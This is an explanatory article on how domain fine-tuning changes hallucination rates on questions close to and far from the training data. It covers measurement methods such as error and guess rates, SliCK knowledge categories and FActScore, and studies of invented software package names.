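# How domain fine-tuning affects hallucination on familiar and out-of-distribution inputs

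## Fine-tuning, hallucination and two senses of "unfamiliar"

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Organisations fine-tune models on medical, scientific, legal or product text to get writing about their subject in the form they want, and partly in the hope of reducing hallucination. A model hallucinates when it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. Domain fine-tuning can reduce wrong answers on questions that resemble the training data, but the same model may still invent answers to other questions, and in some experiments it does so more often than before.

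### Where the facts come from

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and it acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training. In this stage, the developer trains the model on a huge body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). In that text, "the capital of France is" is followed by "Paris" so often that the model predicts better when its weights make "Paris" likely there, so training adjusts the weights in that direction. The model stores a fact only as a tendency to produce the right words after certain other words, not as a record it can look up.

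Closed-book question answering is the standard test of this store. The model gets only the question, with no documents or search engine, so a right answer has to come from its parameters. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, traces the approach to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, which ran fill-in-the-blank tests on early models such as BERT without fine-tuning them first.

A model can store only a limited amount of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites published estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would give a model with 8 billion parameters room for about 2 to 4 gigabytes. The same paper cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

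How often a fact appears in the training text also matters. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified setting that a model fresh from pre-training will hallucinate at a rate of at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors, so cleaning the data would not remove the problem.

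Whether a model knows a fact depends partly on how one asks. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that a fact a model learns on one kind of task frequently fails to appear on another, and that different tasks draw on distinct subsets of parameters for the same fact. These findings are a reason not to picture the store as a database, where a fact is either present or absent.

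### What supervised fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. Suppose a company wants a model that can answer customers' questions about its accounting program. The company writes training pairs from the manual, such as the question "Which menu contains the Export command?" and the target answer "File".

The training software feeds the question and answer to the model together. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the target answer's token. If the model gave "File" a 5% chance, the loss is about 3.0; at 90% it would be about 0.1. The software adds up the losses over the answer, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the total, adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction,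 and moves on to the next batch. It usually leaves the question's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write responses rather than queries. A textbook chapter from Manning calls this prompt masking.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, spell out what this loss pulls the model towards. The implied target gives probability 1 to the observed token and 0 to every other token. The gradient on each token's score is then simply

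predicted probability − target probability.

For "File", the gradient is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, so the update raises its score a lot. If the model had put 0.60 on "Tools", the gradient is +0.60 and the update lowers its score. If the model had put 0.20 on the words that open "I don't know", the update makes them less likely too.

The formula does not depend on whether the model had any basis for answering "File". Xie and colleagues point out that a target token can have a low probability because the target is doubtful or because the model lacks knowledge that the training should supply. Standard SFT pushes the model towards the target in either case. They focus on reasoning data, where several next words may be equally good, but the point also applies to facts.

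SFT can teach a model both the form of the answers and the facts in them, and the form seems to come first. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters learned a question-and-answer format within the first one or two passes over the data, and began to learn new facts only after that. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) interpret their results as supporting the view that models get most of their facts from pre-training, while fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts better. If that is right, a fine-tuned model can make fewer mistakes about a subject without having learned anything new about it.

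Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which is expensive in a large model. Many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here B and A are two thin matrices, the only part that training changes, and γ is a constant that sets the size of the correction. Because B and A are thin, training has far fewer numbers to adjust. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together have about 131,000 entries, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so the tuned model is identical to the base model (the model before fine-tuning) when training begins.

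In experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but falls behind once the dataset exceeds the capacity of the added matrices. For supervised training, it compared losses, not how often the tuned models' answers were true. Freezing the original weights also doesn't guarantee that old answers survive, because the model computes with W plus the correction, and the correction can change any answer.

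### Wrong answers, abstentions and extras

A customer asks where the Export command is, and according to the manual it is in the File menu. "In the Tools menu" is a wrong answer, and "I don't know" is an abstention. "In the File menu, where it has been since version 3" is a right answer with an extra detail. If the manual has nothing about version 3, that detail is unsupported, though it might still be true. A grader who looks only for the word "File" will mark the answer correct and miss the unsupported detail.

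Researchers disagree about which of these to call hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, true or not. In much current work it means fluent text that is factually wrong. In the paper's test case, a model is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well count that as a hallucination, but a researcher who tests general knowledge would not.

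As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose naming the reference first (a document, a database, the world at large), then splitting the answer into separate claims and marking each one true, false or unknown against that reference. In one of their examples, a model asserts that the capital of Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film, is Freedstadt, and that two million people live there. The retrieved document describes Freedonia as fictional and without a capital, so the first claim is false, while the population claim is unknown. Their scheme counts only false claims as hallucinations, whereas the broader definition, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, includes both.

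Other papers define hallucination differently. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows a line of work that separates hallucination from factual error. It counts a response as hallucinated if it doesn't fit the evidence the model was supposed to use, whether or not the response is true. An earlier paper by the OpenAI group, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), mentions another common usage, in which a hallucination is anything without a basis in the training data or the prompt. Kaplan and colleagues use a much narrower definition that counts only wrong answers to questions the model got right before fine-tuning, so a tuned model that makes up a birthday it never knew has not hallucinated in their sense. That definition suits their purpose, which is to measure damage, but their figures are not comparable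 with those from a study that counts every falsehood.

The scoring of abstentions matters just as much. OpenAI's stated preference, quoted by Kalai and colleagues, is for a correct answer, then no answer, then a wrong answer. Plain accuracy scores the last two the same. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Studies of hallucination therefore need both an error rate, which is the share of all questions answered wrongly, and a guess rate, which is how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right answer.

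Another problem is that many studies mark short answers by exact match against a list. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an answer can fail the match because the list lacks a valid alternative name. Some of the answers these studies count as hallucinations will therefore be correct.

### Two ways for a question to be unfamiliar

A new question can be unfamiliar in two ways to the model that the company tuned on its manual. It can look nothing like the manual, or it can require a fact that the model never learned in pre-training, even if it looks exactly like the manual. A question can be unfamiliar in either way, both or neither, which gives four combinations.

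| | The model learned the fact in pre-training | The model did not learn the fact in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| **The question resembles the manual** | "Which keyboard shortcut pastes copied figures into a cell on Windows?" | "After how many minutes does the program lock an idle session?" |
| **The question is far from the manual** | "What is the capital of France?" | "What is the birthday of the librarian in a certain small Welsh village?" |

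The idle-session question is the difficult case. The company chose the number and did not publish it outside the manual, so the model cannot have learned it in pre-training. It may have learned the number during fine-tuning if the manual states it. Otherwise there was nothing to learn, but nothing in the form of the question indicates this, and "After 15 minutes" has the same form as hundreds of good answers in the training set.

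Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two cases in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They say that models tend to give plausible but false answers to questions outside the pre-training distribution, and nonsensical answers to questions outside the fine-tuning distribution. They use "unfamiliar" only for questions that match the fine-tuning data in style but need concepts beyond the pre-trained model's knowledge, as with the idle session. They assume the claim about nonsensical answers rather than test it, and it looks too strong as a general rule, since most fine-tuned models could presumably still name the capital of France even if their fine-tuning data contained no questions like that.

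This makes "out-of-distribution" (OOD) an ambiguous label. A distribution here is the mix of texts a dataset comes from, and at least three are involved: the pre-training text, the fine-tuning data and the test questions. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) therefore classifies experiments by which of these distributions are mismatched. The question about France is outside the company's fine-tuning distribution but well inside the pre-training one, and the reverse is true of the question about the idle session, so either could correctly be called OOD. It is more useful to define OOD by distance from the fine-tuning data and to treat the model's knowledge of the fact separately.

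Even an OOD test can be close to the training data. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions about 12 kinds of relation (such as where a place is or who founded an organisation) and kept 7 other kinds for their OOD test. Both sets are short factual questions built from Wikidata, so results on this test are weak evidence about how, for example, a radiology model would respond to a request for legal advice.

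Neither sense of "unfamiliar" has a sharp boundary. The 2022 review found no precise definition of a domain, only a loose notion of texts that share a topic or style. Knowledge also comes in degrees. To test whether PaLM 2-S knew a fact, Gekhman and colleagues asked the base model the question with ten different sets of four worked examples, each time collecting its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed the fact as unknown only if all of these answers were wrong. When asked where Benedict is, for example, the model gave answers including Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct one, Hubbard County. By this test, 36% of the question set was unknown, and the model's most likely answer was right every time for only 24%. Given what Elhelo and colleagues found, a different type of task might have changed which facts counted as unknown.

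To check its work, the company would naturally hold back some of the manual questions at random and count the errors before and after tuning. Such random splits are the usual practice after fine-tuning, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, although good results within one distribution have often been a poor guide to results outside it. Suppose the company holds back 100 questions, 60 about facts the base model knew and 40 about facts it did not. Tuning cuts the wrong answers among the 60 from 20 to 4. Among the 40 they rise from 32 to 38, because the model has stopped abstaining. The total drops from 52 to 42, and the company reports a real improvement. But the model now makes up more answers about the facts it lacks, and the test contained no questions from far outside the manual. It remains unclear what, if anything, one can infer from a fall in errors on in-domain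 questions about the other three cells of the table.

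## How the gap between in-domain and other inputs is measured

The company with the accounting manual needs a second set of questions, from outside the manual, to measure errors there. It also needs the base model's scores on both sets to tell which errors the tuning caused.

### Testing before and after

The company first picks an in-domain test set and an out-of-distribution one, and removes anything that overlaps with them from the training data. It tests the base model on both sets, fine-tunes it, and tests it again on the same questions. Then it compares how much the results changed on each set.

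Everything except the training has to stay the same between the two tests, including the prompt. In *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law and health, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) told every model to answer only if it was confident, and that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. If the company gave that instruction to the base model alone, the tuned model would probably abstain less for a reason unrelated to its training. The base model also needs to be shown what form of answer the marker expects, which Gekhman and colleagues did by putting four worked examples before each question. Without such examples, a base model might answer "You'll find it under File" and fail a strict marking scheme. The tuned model would then seem to have learned a fact even if training had only made its answers shorter.

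For each test, the company counts the right answers (R), wrong answers (W) and abstentions (A), which add up to the number of questions (N). Two rates follow:

error rate = W / N

guess rate = W / (W + A)

Jackson and colleagues call the guess rate the "hallucination rate". They also put partially correct answers, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8, in a separate category and include them in the denominator.

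The comparison between the two sets is a difference between two changes:

change = error rate after tuning − error rate before tuning

gap = change on the OOD set − change on the in-domain set

Here is an invented example, with 100 questions in each set.

| Invented figures | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, before | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 67% |
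| In-domain, after | 80 | 18 | 2 | 18% | 90% |
| OOD, before | 20 | 45 | 35 | 45% | 56% |
| OOD, after | 20 | 70 | 10 | 70% | 88% |

The in-domain error rate falls by 22 points and the OOD error rate rises by 25, so the gap is 47 points. Reports should give both changes alongside the gap, because a 47-point fall in-domain with no change in the OOD error rate would be an improvement but would produce the same gap.

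It may look odd that the in-domain error rate falls while the guess rate rises. The two are linked:

error rate = guess rate × share of questions not answered correctly

In-domain, that share drops from 60% to 20%, so the error rate falls from 0.40 (0.67 × 0.60) to 0.18 (0.90 × 0.20) despite the higher guess rate. On the OOD set, the share stays at 80%, so the error rate rises because no new right answers offset the increase in guessing.

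A higher guess rate does not by itself prove that the model has become more prone to guess. Suppose 18 of the 20 in-domain abstentions and 22 of the 40 wrong answers became right answers, and nothing else changed. This would produce the same in-domain totals and raise the guess rate to 90% without turning any abstention into a wrong answer. The OOD totals are stronger evidence of increased guessing, because the model gave 25 more wrong answers there and no more right ones.

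Settling such cases requires following each question from the first test to the second. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, do this with a table. Its rows show whether the initial model answered correctly or incorrectly, and its columns show whether the trained model is right, wrong or abstaining. They leave the cell for questions that go from wrong to right blank, which is reasonable because they train models to abstain and not to learn facts. After domain fine-tuning, however, that cell could hold the most questions. The company should therefore record all nine combinations of right, wrong and abstained before and after fine-tuning. The right-to-wrong cell holds the answers that Kaplan and colleagues count as hallucinations.

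With 100 questions per set, the 47-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about ±18 points if the four results are treated as independent samples. Asking the same questions both times usually narrows that margin.

Even a large, well-measured gap may not be due to the manual's content, because training on any set of short, confident answers might reduce abstentions. Researchers could check this by tuning a second copy of the model on the same number of questions, in the same format, about something else. Gekhman and colleagues used 6,142 questions in every version of their training set and kept the mix of question types the same across the versions in their main comparison. Only the share of facts unknown to the base model varied, so they could attribute differences between the tuned models to that share.

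### Sorting questions by what the base model knew

An average over a test set mixes facts the base model knew with facts it didn't. To separate them, Gekhman and colleagues sort facts by how often the base model answers correctly, a method they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They ask the model each question using 10 prompts that differ only in their worked examples. They collect 10 "greedy" answers, for which the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 160 sampled answers, for which it picks tokens partly at random.

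| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

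If the sorting works, a tuned model should still fail on the Unknown test questions, since none of their answers appeared in its training data. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, tuned models got at most 3.2% of them right. With fewer than 10 prompts, more facts that the model did know were misclassified as Unknown. The researchers also tried sorting questions by the probability the base model gave to "True" when shown the correct answer. This method was worse at identifying what the model didn't know, because when both methods classed the same number of questions as unknown, the tuned model later got many more of this method's questions right.

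Generating 170 answers per question took more than 15 million model runs for the full dataset. Other papers use fewer answers. *HACK* (2025) uses one greedy answer and five sampled ones. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) classifies a fact as known if at least seven sampled answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, which leaves out the ambiguous questions in between. *HACK* also focuses on the two extremes, where most of its questions fell. This separates the groups more clearly, but the results don't cover the questions in the middle, and the MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown categories made up 40% of the questions in Gekhman and colleagues' data.

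Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, vary the wording of the question instead of the worked examples. They treat knowledge as accessible if any paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. Labels from about 10 paraphrases agreed well with those from a pool of 30. They also point out that further attempts can move a question from "never right" to "sometimes right" but not back, so the measured share of unknown facts is always an upper limit. SliCK's share of unknown facts is an upper limit for the same reason.

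Repeated sampling can also err in the other direction, by counting lucky guesses as knowledge. Among Gekhman and colleagues' training questions, only 5% of those about which country something is in were classified as Unknown, against 53% of those about where someone was born. Models have surely learned more about countries, but there are only about 200 to choose from, so a model may also name the right one by chance in 170 attempts.

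Kang and colleagues give each question an unfamiliarity score. They too show the base model a few worked examples and then the question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, they sample 12 responses and count the wrong ones, so the score runs from 0 to 12. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct letter. Guessing among the four options gives a score of about 1.4. They can then plot how a tuned model's behavior changes as questions become less familiar. All their test questions come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, so that distance from the training set isn't confused with lack of knowledge.

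### Sorting questions by distance from the training data

Researchers usually test the other sense of "unfamiliar" by keeping some types of question out of training. Gekhman and colleagues first reserved 12 types for their OOD test, then cut them to seven because the other five were too similar to types in the training set. For example, "Where did this person die?" was too close to "Where was this person born?", and a question about the location of a headquarters was too close to one about capitals. They also removed training questions that shared a subject or an answer with the test questions.

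A company with a single manual may have no natural question types to hold out. It can instead measure how similar each test question is to its nearest neighbour in the training set. A separate model, such as Sentence-BERT, converts each question into a list of numbers (a vector) so that questions with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score for a test question q is then

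similarity(q) = the largest value of cos(q, t) over all training questions t

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. This measures closeness of subject and form only. "Which menu contains the Export command?" and "Which menu contains the Import command?" would score very high, though a model could easily know one answer and not the other.

Questions can also be about things that don't exist. If the small Welsh village is made up, nobody can name its librarian, and the only acceptable response is to abstain or to point out that the village doesn't exist. R is then zero, so the error rate equals the guess rate.

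Invented entities have two drawbacks. First, they don't represent the usual gaps in a model's knowledge, which mostly concern subjects it has already encountered. Gekhman and colleagues give the example that a model may have learned that there is a person named Barack Obama but not where he was born, which was one reason they used real facts in their own training sets. Second, a model might learn to abstain when a name is unfamiliar but still guess the birthplaces of people whose names it has encountered.

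The other drawback is that a model can do well on such a test by rejecting everything. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu et al., 2026) presents HaluCheck, a Chinese and English benchmark of how well models detect hallucinations in existing text. Its HaluFake section contains encyclopedia-style passages about fabricated entities, which a model can label as hallucinated, not hallucinated or uncertain. "Uncertain" earns half a point. On the English passages, Qwen3-8B scored 95.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 53.4%. But Gemini answered "uncertain" 93.2% of the time, and its score implies that it labeled the rest hallucinated, so it never accepted a fabrication as real. Qwen accepted 3% of them. On a balanced mix of true and altered passages, Qwen was right only 54% of the time, which suggests that it labels most passages hallucinated whether or not they are true. A test with invented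 entities therefore needs to include real, answerable questions, and it should report abstentions separately instead of giving them half points.

### Marking the answers

Exact match is the simplest scoring method, but it rejects some correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues inspected 100 answers that failed exact match and found that 90 were wrong, six paraphrased the correct answer, and four gave it at a different level of detail. An error of this size has little effect on the comparison if it is the same before and after tuning. But tuning changes how a model phrases its answers, so it is worth inspecting a sample of rejected answers both times.

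A second language model can judge an answer's meaning rather than its spelling. Jackson and colleagues tried four candidates and chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because its marks agreed best with manual grading. The same judge should mark both tests. When Qiu and colleagues had two judges mark how well models located errors in a text, the average score was 37% with one and 32% with the other. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, so either could be used to compare models, but switching judges between tests could produce a five-point change even if performance stayed the same.

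The marking scheme also needs a rule for hedged answers. "I'm not sure, but maybe the File menu" could count as right or as an abstention. Kim and colleagues class it as expressed uncertainty, and they reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that a model gives without any such warning. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should keep the two apart, and four said that they had done so in their own work. (Whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right is a separate measurement, calibration error.)

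Long answers are harder, because one paragraph can contain 30 statements, some true and some not. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and check each one against a chosen source. The score is

FActScore = average, over all prompts the model answered, of (supported facts / all facts)

FActScore checked individual facts in model-written biographies against Wikipedia, which supported 58% of those from the ChatGPT of early 2023. Pairs of human annotators gave the same label to 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the model that wrote them, and an automated version of the check came within 2% of the human scores.

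FActScore leaves abstentions out of its average, which can distort a comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. ChatGPT abstained on 14% of the prompts. If tuning makes a model write about people it used to abstain on, the two averages cover different people. It would be safer to compare only the prompts the model answered both times and to count abstentions separately. Min and colleagues also found that facts later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones, so a tuned model may score better only because its answers are shorter.

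Biographies are also an unusually easy kind of text to split up. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticise FActScore and SAFE, a similar method, for extracting claims that nobody could check or would want to, such as "3.2 is a number". Their own method takes only verifiable claims, leaves out advice, opinions and fiction, and checks each claim against up to 10 Google results. It also penalises answers that say too little. If a response has C claims, S of them with support, then

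precision P = S / C

recall R = the smaller of S / K and 1

score = 2PR / (P + R)

where K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. A response with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.8. If K is 20, its recall is 0.4 and its score is 0.53. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that all the tested models made in a given domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs the method with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, and anyone testing a model before and after tuning should fix K once.

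In both methods, an "unsupported" claim may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against the search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. This would be a serious problem for the accounting company if its manual isn't on the public web. Google results would support very little of what the tuned model correctly repeats from the manual, so the in-domain answers would seem full of hallucinations. The company should check those answers against the manual and the OOD answers against another source. The two scores will then differ partly because the sources differ in coverage, which is another reason to compare changes in the scores rather than their levels.

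### How a comparison can mislead

The most basic mistake is leaving out the base model's score. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026) tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 2023 on 1,260 question-and-answer pairs about a software library called Lamini. GPT-4 judged 44% of the tuned model's test answers correct and another 38% correct with extra details. The paper does not give the untuned model's score on the same questions, so readers can't tell how much of the combined 82% came from the tuning. It also does not check whether the extra details were true.

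The test questions were also very close to the training questions, with an average similarity of 0.89 to the nearest one. Porwal and colleagues recognized this problem and ran a stricter test on 39 functions from the library. The model gave an acceptable description of 20 of the 23 functions with self-explanatory names, such as "add_data", but of only 3 of the other 16. For the functions it had described acceptably, they then reversed the task and asked which function would do a given job. The model named 9 of the 20 with self-explanatory names and none of the other 3. When they asked about those nine again as multiple-choice questions, with similar made-up names as alternatives, it chose correctly only once. The sample is small, but the model seems to have mostly been working out what functions do from their names, which its 82% score on near-duplicate questions did not reveal.

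OOD sets can also be harder or easier than the in-domain set. An and Xu trained models on one set of questions and tested them on three others. Before this training, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 49% right on the in-domain set and 68%, 37% and 65% on the OOD sets. Someone who tested only the trained model could conclude that it generalised well or badly depending on which OOD set they used. Subtracting the base model's score removes much of this problem but not all, because the error rate of a model that already gets 90% of a set wrong can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

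It is better to match the in-domain and out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets by what the base model knew, or to compare them within each SliCK category. Gekhman and colleagues' sets happen to match well. Unknown questions made up 33% of the in-domain set and 35% of the OOD set, and HighlyKnown questions made up 24% and 25%. This is one reason to take seriously their finding that harm from new facts spreads to other question types.

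Many studies report only accuracy and treat a fall in it as a rise in hallucination. This is valid if the model always answers, because every question it doesn't get right is then an error. Gekhman and colleagues rely on this in their main experiments, in which the models did not abstain. If a model can abstain, accuracy no longer determines the hallucination rate, because some of the questions it doesn't get right may be abstentions. In the invented example, OOD accuracy is 20% both before and after tuning, so accuracy alone would not show the harm.

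In Jackson and colleagues' results from November 2025, as in the SimpleQA scores of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the model with more right answers also gave more wrong ones. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a guess rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right with a guess rate of 26%. Applying each guess rate to the questions the model did not get right gives wrong answers on roughly 49% of all questions for GPT-5 and about 22% for Haiku. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks score abstentions, rather than adding more hallucination tests. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) recommends judging a model by its accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer, and also reports coverage, the share of questions it attempts. On the invented OOD set, accuracy on attempted questions falls from 31% to 22% while coverage rises from 65% to 90%, so the harm is visible again.

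Some teams have no reference answers and rely on a detector, which is a model or statistical method that flags likely hallucinations. Kim and colleagues tested published detection methods on two models and found that the methods flagged expressed uncertainty more readily than confident errors. With such a detector, a model that stops hedging and starts guessing could appear to hallucinate less.

Hallucination detectors can also fail outside their own training distribution. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with LoRA on thousands of HaluCheck examples, and both became better at spotting hallucinations in HaluCheck's own test set. On benchmarks from other research groups, both improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on records of AI agents at work, although the training data had included English text and agent records. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the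 synthetic errors in the training data differed in type and context from the errors in the other benchmarks. Such a detector could be least reliable on the OOD half of the comparison, where the company most needs it. Before trusting one, the company would have to check a sample of answers by hand from both test sets, before and after tuning, to see whether the detector makes the same kinds of mistakes in all four sets of answers.

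## Fewer errors on questions close to the training data

The accounting company mostly wants right answers to questions like those in its manual. Fine-tuning can reduce errors on these questions, and it reduces some kinds of error by a large amount. But the benefit can shrink quickly when the questions change, even if the subject stays the same.

### A software library in 1,260 questions

Porwal and colleagues' study of the Lamini library resembles the company's project in that both use a small dataset about one product and a model cheap enough for a small organisation to run. To save memory, the researchers compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. They then trained only LoRA matrices, about 1.2% of the parameters, for four passes over the data.

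On the held-back questions, GPT-4 marked 18.4% of the tuned model's answers wrong, counting partly right answers as wrong. The model's answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers. In one case, the model correctly replied that customers can fine-tune Lamini's models on their own data, then added details about the computing power this takes. Porwal and colleagues attribute such additions to pre-training. This one was harmless, but an unrequested detail about a customer's tax settings might cause harm.

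They also had GPT-4 merge pairs of test questions into 38 more complex ones. The model got nine of these wrong, or 23.7%. At its earlier error rate it would have got seven wrong, so merging the questions made little difference. In one error, the model replied that Lamini can process audio and video, but the reference answer describes it as a text product that might need other tools for video.

Results were much worse for the 39 function names, although all of them came from the training data. The model could describe most of the functions with self-explanatory names, but only 3 of the 16 others, such as "test_cache" and "improve". Only one name passed the multiple-choice test.

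Each question on that test had five options, so random guessing would have gotten about two of the nine right. The one remaining function, filter_fn, which filters data, went on to a fourth and final test. The model agreed that filter_fn and a function in another company's product both filter data, but when asked whether the two had any similarities, it answered that they had none.

The tuned model failed to describe 16 of the 39 functions, although the training data contained the information and the model had trained on it four times. Porwal and colleagues had no official descriptions to mark against, so they gave the untuned model the question-and-answer pairs that mentioned a function and asked it for a 30-word summary, which became the reference answer. The untuned model could therefore apparently explain these functions when given the text.

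This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model makes fewer errors on questions that resemble the training data than on questions that test the same material in another way. Without a score for the untuned model, we can't tell whether fine-tuning reduced errors.

### Package names that don't exist

Research on invented software packages does include comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that a programmer can install with one command, and Python's public registry, PyPI, lists more than 700,000. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. This is a security problem because anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can publish malicious code under names that models often invent, then wait for a programmer or an automated coding agent to install it.

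Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models on about 40,000 programming questions. The models invented 205,474 different package names, and 19.7% of the packages they recommended did not exist. The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on data free of invented packages. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, report the following figures for those tuned models, including scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

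| Model | Invented names, before → after | HumanEval problems solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.1% → 2.7% | 72.6% → 45.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% → 10.3% | 18.3% → 4.3% |

The drop in invented names is impressive, especially for DeepSeek-Coder. But that model also lost more than a third of its ability to solve programming problems, and CodeLlama lost about three quarters, which seems a bad trade for a coding assistant. The tuned models also followed instructions less well. They broke the output format of a second test, HFuzzer, so often that Liu, Liu and colleagues could not use it to score them. These losses show that the training affected much more than package names, but not that the models invented more elsewhere, since a failed programming problem is not a hallucination.

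Both models date from 2023, but *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-evaluation of 2026 frontier models that found no improvement on the original rates.

The measured rate of package hallucination depends on how a study decides which packages are real. Python's built-in modules need no installation, so the package registry PyPI need not list them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named, but the figure would have been 32.3% without an allowance for built-in modules. The date of the package list also matters. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, count a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. With a newer list, an invented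 name would count as correct if an attacker had since registered it.

The rate is also calculated per package name rather than per question, so a model can lower it by adding real packages to its answers. In one HFuzzer run, Liu, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder retrieved information about real packages. The share of invented names fell by almost a third, from 8.4% to 5.8%, partly because the model named 24% more packages in total. The number of invented names fell less sharply, from 155 to 132.

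None of these rates measures whether a real package suits the task, so a model that recommended the same popular package for every task would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

### How quickly the benefit fades

The best evidence on how far the effects of fine-tuning extend comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, who tested the same tuned models at several distances from the training data. They used DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they collected prompts on which more than half of its answers had contained an invented package. They trained the model on 50 of these prompts to reply with only the real packages from its earlier answers. They did this with four separate sets of 50 prompts and averaged the results.

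The table gives the share of invented names before and after this ordinary fine-tuning. The first two columns cover recommending packages, the task the models trained on. In the other two, the models had to write installation commands or complete programs.

| Model | Training prompts | Unseen prompts | Installation commands | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 41% → 2% | 44% → 21% | 30% → 25% | 26% → 27% |
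| Qwen3 | 50% → 9% | 46% → 26% | 36% → 0% | 28% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1 | 43% → 31% | 43% → 35% | 35% → 0% | 24% → 0% |

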